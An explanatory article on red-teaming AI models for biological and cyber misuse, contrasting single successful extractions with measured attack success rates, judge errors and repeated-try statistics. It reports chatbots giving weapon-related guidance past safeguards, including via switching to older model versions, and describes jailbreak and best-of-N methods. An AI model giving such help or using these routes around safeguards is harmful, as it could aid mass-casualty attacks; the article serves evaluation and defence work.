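# What one successful red-team attack shows about AI risk, and what measured success rates show

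## How AI models are tested for dangerous help

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour before real attackers do. The target is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the attack is often just text. For example, a microbiologist might spend an afternoon trying to persuade a chatbot to help with a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes red-teaming in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* as a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation.

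Red teams look for many kinds of harm, from hate speech to leaks of private data. Biological, chemical and cyber attacks get special attention because a single success could hurt a great many people. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023, focuses its misuse work on these areas for this reason, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Models have also become skilled in these areas. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they overtook biologists with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete hacking tasks that typically require ten years of experience. Vaccine researchers and network defenders want much of the same knowledge, which is one reason developers mostly try to control its use rather than leave it out of their models.

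Some developers specify in advance which model abilities they would find intolerable without adequate protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In November 2026 OpenAI concluded that its new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, according to an assessment quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. Developers with such thresholds need to test each new model to find out which ones it has reached.

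### Who does the testing

Companies that build AI models do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Its members sometimes play a criminal and sometimes an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

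Companies also bring in outside testers. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025) include staff at contracting firms that test other organizations' systems, and one described the job as "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". Testing in biology requires more specialized experts. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, had its own virologists question OpenAI's model by hand before its public release.

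Governments have also built testing teams. The British institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, and its experts pose as attackers with the companies' agreement. In the United States, the biologist Steph Guerra built up the federal government's ability to test models for national-security weaknesses at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as she recounts in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

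Members of the public can also help test models. One way is through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. The UK AI Security Institute mentions bounties for safeguard bypasses as one way to identify attacks that are spreading on the internet. *Reality Check* (2025) treats public red-teaming challenges as a complement to expert work because public participants widen the range of risks that testing covers.

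One group's testing cannot replace another's. A virologist with early access and the developer's help can try things that a bounty entrant with an ordinary account cannot, but a few thousand entrants will think of odd approaches that would never occur to a virologist. Any reported result should therefore state who attacked the model, what access they had and how long they spent.

### Ability and safeguards

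A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter the models' inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. A typical safeguard is a filter that blocks an answer about nerve agents before the user sees it.

Testers have to check separately whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether its safeguards keep users from reaching it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has separate chapters for capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development that covers both.

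SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of how testers pull the two apart. OpenAI supplied the same underlying model in several configurations. One of them, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had no biological safeguards. Another ran without the separate filters for biology, so that only the model's own training stood between the tester and an answer. The rest had the full protection of the public product. In one of the tests, the model had to find ways past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The railfree version scored 69.8%, so the ability was plainly there. How often each version refused to take part is a separate finding:

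| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological safeguards active | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Railfree | None | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | The model's own refusals | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | The model's own refusals | 100% |
| Public configurations | Refusals and filters | 100% |

The 2.1% figure was surprising because earlier OpenAI models in the same configuration had refused every request. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the public release. Ordinary customers would not have noticed a difference, because the filters blocked all of these requests. But the first version had almost no other protection against anyone who got past the filters or had them switched off as a trusted user.

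Testing what a model can do is different from testing its safeguards, though people easily confuse the two. The British institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions that the institute tested the model without the guardrails of the public version. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show how often a customer could get the public version to do the same.

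A safeguard can fail without creating a danger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may have only rudimentary knowledge of weapons, so testers may not need to check it for that risk. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that when a model complies with a request in its safeguard tests, the answer may still be inaccurate or unusable by a novice.

Much safeguard testing consists of searching for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour. For example, a tester might find wording that gets the model to explain one forbidden laboratory step but fails on the next question. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, so a tester can use it to ask about each step in turn. This makes it far more useful to somebody planning an attack with many steps. The 100% figures in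 the table cover only the requests in SecureBio's test, and a new jailbreak could still lower them.

Even a complete and accurate answer may change little if the same material is in any university library. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools and information. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each attacker as standing on a partly built ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials and equipment; a model may add the rungs one attacker lacks but give another nothing new. To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to people with and without the model and compare how many succeed.

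The UK AI Security Institute ran a comparison of this kind with people who had no scientific background. Those who used advanced models to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If one in five had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, the same ratio would mean that a little over half succeeded with a model. A feasible plan also does not guarantee success in the laboratory. CSIS compares this finding with a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task.

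### Two kinds of result

Every test needs a judge, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a success. The judge might be a virologist who decides whether an answer would work in the lab, or a second language model that grades thousands of answers overnight. The choice of judge matters more now because red-teaming, which began as a search for flaws, is also used to measure success rates.

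Microsoft's team at first looked mainly for conventional security holes. Bullwinkel and colleagues still insist that red-teaming differs from benchmarking, which scores models on a fixed set of questions, because new models can bring new harms that no existing question set covers. But as the number of products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, and the team built software to do part of the work. When a program sends the attacks, they are easy to count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red-teaming, which traditionally gave qualitative information, now increasingly yields attack success rates, the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) already calls the rate a standard metric, but *Red Teaming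 AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or the criteria for assessing it.

A developer may therefore receive two very different messages about the same model. Here is an invented pair:

- A virologist got a usable answer after two days.
- 12 of 400 scripted attacks succeeded.

One verified red-team success is an existence proof, which shows that an attack can work but not how often. An attack success rate, such as 3%, measures how often attacks work across a set of attempts. Both results can be true of one model in the same week, and neither can be worked out from the other.

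The virologist's result does not include how many experts tried. She may have been the only one, or thirty others may have tried for two days each and failed. It is also unclear whether she could succeed again with a different question.

The 400 attacks give a success rate, but they were run by a script rather than a skilled attacker. A simple script like this only sends its prompts and records the replies. A virologist would notice if one reply came closer than the others to giving dangerous help, and could spend the rest of the day following it up. The 388 failures are therefore weak evidence about how an expert would fare. The 3% success rate also depends on which requests somebody chose to put in the script, and such rates have other problems too.

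The record of the virologist's two days is more useful for repairing safeguards than the results of the 400 attacks, because engineers can trace where the safeguards failed. They would then want to rerun the 400 attacks to check whether the fix had weakened anything else. According to OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes, the company changed where its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

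Deciding whether to release a model is harder, because a 3% rate together with one expert success may mean that the model gives dangerous help to almost nobody except the few people best placed to use it. A developer that is unsure can wait. OpenAI says it held back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose a more formal method, in which red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards and the developer uses that estimate in a numerical model of uplift to judge whether the remaining risk is low. Withdrawing a model, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, raises the same questions, but people already rely on the model, so a mistake also hurts them.

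## What one successful extraction proves

Suppose the virologist in the invented example did get a usable answer and kept a full record of the session. She would have refuted both the claim that this model never gives such help and the claim that nobody can get past these safeguards. Because both claims are absolute, one counterexample is enough, even if thirty other experts tried and failed.

The red-teamer's success refutes the claim about the safeguards only if they were switched on. For example, a dangerous answer from SecureBio's railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra would not refute it.

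Neither refutation is likely to surprise people who attack models professionally. Amy Chang, who heads AI threat and security research at Cisco, told the Wall Street Journal that no developer can completely protect a model from a sufficiently persistent user, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. A developer that already assumes this learns little from the fact that an attack succeeded, but the details of how it worked may be very useful.

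The success also doesn't show how often the model gives this kind of help, how much expertise it takes to get the answer, or whether following it would produce a weapon. The model might help one questioner in ten or one in ten million, and the questioner could need a doctorate or only a prompt copied from a web forum.

### From an answer to a danger

People often go straight from "an expert obtained it" to "the model is dangerous", meaning that the model makes a serious attack noticeably more likely. That step needs four premises:

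- The output came from the model as deployed, with the safeguards that its users face.
- It is correct and complete enough to use.
- It goes beyond what other sources would have given the same person.
- A person with harmful intent could obtain it too.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who is 80% sure of the first, and 80% sure of each later one if those before it are true, should be about 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a premise is false, the model could still be dangerous, but showing that would take other evidence.

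The best-known real cases come from The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026). Scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the newspaper. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that an unreleased chatbot an AI company hired him to test in the summer of 2025 told him how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it in a public transit system. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, one of which contained a recipe for a new toxin. An anonymous scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and it gave him 8,000 words of instructions.

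OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. None of the three denies in the article that its chatbot produced the text. The dispute is therefore about the four premises, and whichever side is right, the conversations still prove that the chatbots can produce such text.

### The version that people can use

Relman tested the chatbot before its release. He said the company added some safeguards afterwards, but he thought them insufficient. His results are therefore evidence about a version that the public never had. Somebody would have to repeat his questions on the released version to find out whether it would do the same, and outsiders can't do that because a confidentiality agreement keeps him from naming the chatbot.

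A successful extraction can go out of date quickly. If a tester had extracted something from the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received, the finding would have been accurate for that version, but OpenAI replaced that version before the public release.

Google used a defence of this kind when its spokesperson said that Esvelt's conversations came from an earlier Gemini model and that the newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. This defence works only if customers can no longer use the earlier model, and older versions are often still available. When New York Times reporters asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, the current version refused and suggested switching to a previous one, which answered in detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company had set up this switch on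 purpose because older models were less likely to give harmful information. That may be true on average, but it was not true for this microbe. "The model as deployed" should therefore include every version that customers can still select.

### Correct and complete

A virologist can check one answer line by line in an afternoon. But many reported successes come from automated runs that produce thousands of answers, and a program usually grades them.

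*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind in which the judge counted many successful jailbreaks. People who read the answers found that most were refusals, which the judge had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

Their explanation is a piece of arithmetic that applies to any test for something rare. Suppose that 5% of attacks truly succeed. The judge flags 90% of the true successes, but it also raises a false alarm on 30% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attacks:

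| | Flagged as a success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Failures | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

The judge flags nine out of ten genuine successes, but only 45 of the 330 answers it flags, about 14%, are genuine. False alarms outnumber genuine successes because there are nineteen failures for every success.

The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, gives the same answer. A flag is three times as probable for a true success as for a failure (0.9 ÷ 0.3). Before a flag, the odds that an attack succeeded are 1 to 19. A flag triples them to 3 to 19, or 3 chances in 22.

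A second judge can help a lot. Noumi and colleagues add one that checks only the flagged answers and passes 85% of the true successes and 10% of the failures. That leaves about 38 true successes and 28 or 29 failures, so 57% of the remaining reports are genuine. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Judges that are two prompts to the same underlying model tend to fail on the same answers, and in the extreme case the second judge adds nothing.

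The 30% false-alarm rate is a rough figure for simple judges that look for telltale phrases. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judge wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes. If 5% of attacks succeeded, about 64% of the successes reported by that judge would be genuine. The estimate that six in seven reported successes are spurious is therefore a reason to be wary of crude judges when successes are rare, but not a reason to dismiss a report whose judge someone has checked.

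That system had the opposite weakness, missing 23.6% of the true jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. For anyone trying to show that an attack can succeed, a miss can be worse than a false alarm, because a person can reread the flagged answers but will probably never look at the others. Noumi and colleagues add that many testing tools record an attack as failed when the judge could not score the answer, for instance because the provider blocked it partway. They suspect that these answers include a disproportionate number of real successes.

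Readers also can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on one test as it was on another. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four automated judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. When the most sensitive judge flagged an answer as harmful, it was right 83.5% of the time, but Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the answers in the set were harmful. If only 5% had been harmful and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, about one flag in four would have been right. The other three judges, all general-purpose language models with a short grading instruction, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise reports that such judges become unreliable when the attacks, the models or the data change.

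An answer that a program flags is therefore only a candidate for an existence proof until a competent person has read all of it. One paper claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the opening of an answer that appeared to give instructions for a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and read the answers to the end. They found nothing that would help anyone make explosives.

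Souly and colleagues used the term "empty jailbreak" for cases where the model neither refuses nor helps. Many judges at the time counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and a judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did on average. Their own judge gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing it is. Its average score was within about 0.01 of the human average.

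A convincing answer can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points to earlier work in which models produced deceptive answers that sounded harmful and fooled the judges. Human labels have gaps too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judges, counts answers that people labelled "partially successful" as successes. This is reasonable for comparing judges, but a protocol missing its most difficult step might be labelled "partially successful" and so count as a success. Researchers were still working on telling real answers from empty ones in October 2026, when *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposed another method.

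Even an answer with real content may be worse than the one the model would have given without a jailbreak. This is hard to measure on dangerous questions, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used harmless ones in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, got past the refusals with eight jailbreaks, and graded the responses. The "tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy lost to the jailbreak. A fall from 90% correct to 45% would be a tax of one half.

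Some of the eight jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst cut it by 92% in mathematics. How well a jailbreak got past refusals did not predict how good the answers would be, and larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

Newer models differ in this last respect. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models made by Anthropic, where all the authors work. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost only 7.7%. Under the strongest jailbreak, Opus lost about 2%. Losses were larger on questions that take more reasoning, and reached 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out by itself.

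Zhu and colleagues also used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones and tested only one company's models, and most of their jailbreaks no longer get past current filters. But the direction of the result is clear enough to weaken this objection. A sceptic could reasonably assume in 2024 that a jailbroken answer was a poor one, but needs to find the actual mistakes when the answer comes from a leading model in 2026.

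The April accounts support this premise unevenly. The scientist who received the virus protocol said it was not entirely accurate, though he thought it could still significantly help someone with malicious intent. Esvelt went further in 2023. He asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, received accurate instructions, and put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House. This is better evidence than a transcript because it shows that at least the first stage leads to real materials. It does not show that the remaining stages would have worked, and Esvelt is a very unusual user.

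### What the expert adds

An expert who tests a chatbot also affects the result. For example, a beginner whose bread failed to rise can tell the chatbot only that it didn't rise. A professional baker asks whether water at 65°C would have killed the yeast, and the chatbot agrees. The baker's transcript contains a correct diagnosis, but she supplied most of it in her question.

She also knows which answers to ignore. If the chatbot lists four possible causes, she will recognize the right one, while the beginner may waste three loaves on the others. The expert's advantage grows with the length of the task. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will get all ten steps right only about 35% of the time. An expert who notices the mistakes can correct them and finish, but a beginner who can't will fail about two times in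 three, even if he does everything else perfectly.

Nikolić and colleagues point out that it takes significant expertise to tell whether a dangerous answer is any good, so a test without an expert may not establish that the output is correct. Involving an expert may solve this, but then it is unclear how much of the success is due to the model.

The April accounts differ a good deal in how much expertise the questions required. Esvelt often questions chatbots as a version of himself, a scientist exploring the details of virology, so his knowledge probably shapes both his questions and his follow-ups. The request for the virus protocol needed much less expertise, since anyone could ask for a "step-by-step protocol". The scientist's training mattered afterwards, when he had to judge which parts of the 8,000-word answer were wrong.

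The best reply to the worry about leading questions is Relman's remark that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If an answer contains a useful step that the expert had neither mentioned nor thought of, his question can't have supplied it, which removes much of the worry.

Some of the worry remains, because earlier questions in the same conversation may have revealed that the user was a specialist, and a beginner might have received a vaguer answer. Relman also had to judge the accuracy of what he read, and part of it was outside his field. A microbiologist can judge whether a change to a pathogen would defeat a treatment, but assessing a supposed security lapse in a transit system takes different expertise. The article does not report that anyone checked the supposed lapse.

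A second expert could separate the chatbot's contribution from the tester's by marking every correct and necessary step in the transcript that the chatbot stated before the tester did. The New York Times did part of this work by showing the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". His opinion makes it less likely that the testers were too easily impressed, but it doesn't show what the chatbot would have given a person without their training.

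### Beyond other sources

Google also replied that, according to its biology experts, some of the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations was already public. In those conversations, the chatbot ranked diseases by the damage they could do to the cattle industry and explained how to get a biological weapon through airport security.

A successful jailbreak can still give an attacker nothing new. The 313 test questions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* are an extreme case. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the answers would not create a hazard. A jailbreak that got full answers to all of them would be a serious failure of the safeguards, but it would save an attacker at most a few hours per answer, and probably much less.

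A chatbot can help someone even if every sentence it writes has a public source. The pieces of a protocol may be spread over twenty papers, some of them outdated, and somebody has to find them, choose between them and put them in order. A chatbot that does this in a minute saves the person that work. The important measure is uplift, or how much the chatbot adds to what the person could have done without it. A transcript can't show uplift because nobody knows what the person would have found alone. The UK AI Security Institute's virus-recovery study could measure it because one group had only the internet.

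This premise is also hard to establish together with the one about correctness. An expert can easily confirm an answer that matches a published protocol, but a search might have turned up the same protocol. If the answer is truly new, no search would have found it, but the expert has nothing to check it against. Claude's recipe for a toxin that would sterilize rodents has this problem. Esvelt said that a biologist could adapt it to people relatively easily, and Sanderford replied that "plausible-sounding text" is very different from what someone would need to act. A laboratory would have to make and test the toxin to settle the disagreement, and there is good reason not to do that.

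In the weather-balloon conversation, ChatGPT first declined to help Esvelt model the spread of biological material, then modelled how pollen would drift over a large city. OpenAI said that this would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought that such logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Both could be right if they have different people in mind, since the details may help somebody who already has the organism but not somebody who can't grow it.

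### From the tester to an attacker

Only the company and its testers had access to the chatbot that Relman tested. His result supports the premise about attackers only if the released version behaves the same way.

The reporters' own attempt is more useful here. They tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, and it discussed details of the virus at the centre of Esvelt's White House demonstration. This is good evidence that someone without special access can get past those safeguards and get an answer. But the reporters already knew which virus to ask about, and the article doesn't say whether the details were accurate enough to use, so the attempt is poor evidence of how useful the answer was.

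Digital Trends, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users who had not been invited to test the model asked it about poisons and biological weapons, and that specialists who later read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. Some of these users may have been students or novelists, however, and the accuracy of the information doesn't show whether a novice could have used it.

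An attacker also faces risks that a hired tester doesn't. OpenAI banned accounts involved in those conversations. Account monitoring may come too late to stop the first dangerous answer, but it can stop later ones, and a complicated weapon takes many answers. Getting one dangerous answer in a test therefore doesn't show that a customer could keep going for weeks without being noticed.

The expert's own contribution matters less if the attacker is an expert too. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus from instructions and compared the job to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he was concerned about AI in the hands of experienced people. An expert tester is a fair stand-in for them, because they would ask the same leading questions.

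In at least one case, police allege that the user intended harm. In August 2025, officers in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician whom they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI's spokesperson said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already accessible online. If these accounts are true, a person with harmful intent consulted the model, but it may have given him nothing that an ordinary search would not have.

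## What a success rate measures

Testers use the attack success rate to measure how often such attempts succeed, which the cases so far don't show. In the invented test from the opening section, 12 of 400 scripted attacks succeeded, a rate of 3%.

A red-team success rate depends on the model, the requests, the attacker, the judge and the attempt budget, which is the number of tries the attacker gets at each request. People often read the rate as a property of the model alone, but Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a different way of attacking or scoring changes it even when the model stays the same.

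### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the invented test used 400 different requests, with one try at each, and a judge that accepted any answer that wasn't a refusal. The testers then repeat it several times, changing one thing each time. They might get these results, which are also invented:

| Change from the original test | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 400 | 3% |
| Model: filters switched off | 40 of 400 | 10% |
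| Requests: only the 100 mildest | 9 of 100 | 9% |
| Attacker: a specialist writes each prompt | 32 of 400 | 8% |
| Judge: an expert accepts only usable answers | 4 of 400 | 1% |
| Attempt budget: five tries at each request | 36 of 400 | 9% |

Of the five changes, only switching off the filters alters the system being tested. Even without that change, the success rate ranges from 1% to 9%. A company could therefore publish 1% and a critic 9% for the same system, and both would be real results.

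The original 3% was also an average over requests with different success rates. Nine of the 12 successes came from the 100 mildest requests, a rate of 9%, while the rate for the other 300 was 1%. If the testers had included more mild requests, the overall rate would have been higher even though the model would have been no more dangerous.

If testers try each of 400 requests five times, they still divide by 400, because they count requests rather than tries. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading for this reason. Most published rates are the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attack achieved, so a study can raise its rate just by allowing more attacks per goal.

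A published figure can be hard to use because of what it counts. Kaur discusses a test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which the company sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts. It found four prompts (1.2%) where the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. About half the answers to one of those four were harmful, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful in total. Users receive individual answers, and outsiders cannot calculate the rate per answer without that total.

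### When two rates can be compared

Most people look up a success rate to compare it with another, to see which model is safer or whether a fix worked. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons.

Chouldechova and colleagues call one condition for comparing success rates conceptual coherence. Each measured rate estimates an underlying probability, and the two probabilities must be worth comparing. The researchers give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair.

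The other condition is measurement validity, which means each measured rate must be a good estimate of what it is meant to estimate. A test can fail this condition because its requests aren't harmful or its judge makes mistakes.

In one example of an invalid comparison, Huang and colleagues tested a new jailbreak against an established one on Llama 2, a model made by Meta. The new jailbreak scored 0.89 and the old one 0.31. For the old jailbreak, they judged one answer to each request. For the new one, they collected 392 answers to each request, and a program picked the most promising one to be judged. If each answer has just a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%. The new jailbreak might therefore have scored higher even if it were no better.

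Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition succeeds without a jailbreak. They put 160 plain requests to a small version of Llama 2, took 50 answers to each, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks with a similar number of tries, the best scored 88% on this model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, but anyone who announces a new jailbreak should have to show that it beats repetition.

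Some of the 160 "harmful" requests behind the 83% success rate are harmless, as Chouldechova and colleagues note in their discussion of validity. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. So part of the 83% probably consists of answers that the model was right to give.

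Judge errors can also distort a comparison between two models, even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both. In a constructed example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

### Running the same test again

A success rate can also change when testers repeat the same test. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. If a language model judges the responses, its verdict on the same response can vary for the same reason.

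In May 2026, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, measured how much this matters. They ran four published jailbreak methods against five models from Meta, Google and IBM, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, judged the responses. A jailbreak usually counts as successful after one verdict of "harmful", but Monteuuis and colleagues required ten in a row.

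The strict test lowered the success rate in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, by 12 to 24 percentage points. For example, one method fell from 96% to 80%. The paper's summary gives a maximum drop of 30 points. That matches a related experiment, in which prompts accepted after one success did up to 30 points worse on the strict test than prompts that had succeeded ten times.

The judge caused the 12-to-24-point drop. When Monteuuis and colleagues set it to always give the same verdict on the same answer, the drop disappeared. In their example, seven of ten answers are clearly harmful and three are borderline. If the judge in effect tosses a coin for each borderline answer, the measured rate can be anywhere from 70% to 100% for the same ten answers.

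The lower rates are also imperfect estimates. The stricter rule requires the judge to call an answer harmful ten times in a row, and an answer that it calls harmful nine times out of ten has only a 35% chance of passing. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so one changed result moves the rate by ten percentage points. The attacks ranked in the same order under the stricter rule, which suggests that comparisons within one study are more reliable than the absolute rates.

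An attacker may not care much whether a jailbreak works consistently. If it works once in ten runs and gives a good answer, she can save the answer and doesn't need it to work again.

### Many tries by one attacker

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are also independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chances of the next, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

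1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each try has an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 95% chance in a hundred. A model can therefore look safe in a single-try test and still be likely to fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

Published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 provide a check on the formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63.0% within a hundred. The table compares these figures with the formula and with a slightly more complicated model.

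| Tries | Measured | Independent tries at 4.7% | Two kinds of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is roughly right at ten tries but badly wrong at a hundred, probably because some targets, meaning things the attacker wants the model to do, are much easier than others.

The last column shows the results if 37% of the targets never give way and each of the others gives way on 7.5% of tries. The average success rate over all the targets is then 4.7%. After a hundred tries, nearly all the vulnerable targets have given way, so more tries add almost nothing. No target has a success rate of 4.7%, since each one's rate is either 7.5% or zero.

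A spread of this kind always makes the formula overstate the defender's risk if the chance of success against each target stays the same from one try to the next. Attacks on the easy targets succeed early, so the remaining tries go to the difficult ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a more general model. They give each harmful request its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and the average chance is α ÷ (α + β). After a large number of tries *N*, the success rate is approximately:

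1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

*C* is the constant Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The term *C* × *N*^(−α) is the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* tries, and α controls how fast that share shrinks. If α is 1, ten times as many tries cut the share to a tenth of its previous value. If α is 0.25, the same increase cuts it only to 56%, because many of the requests have almost no chance of success.

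A ranking of attacks based on single tries can be wrong when an attacker keeps trying. Feng and colleagues tried two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. One attack succeeded less often on a single try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues' model also saves a lot of testing. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, while a simple baseline method was off by about 12 points. But they warn that α and β are specific to the requests, attacker, target model and judge, and may change if any of these do.

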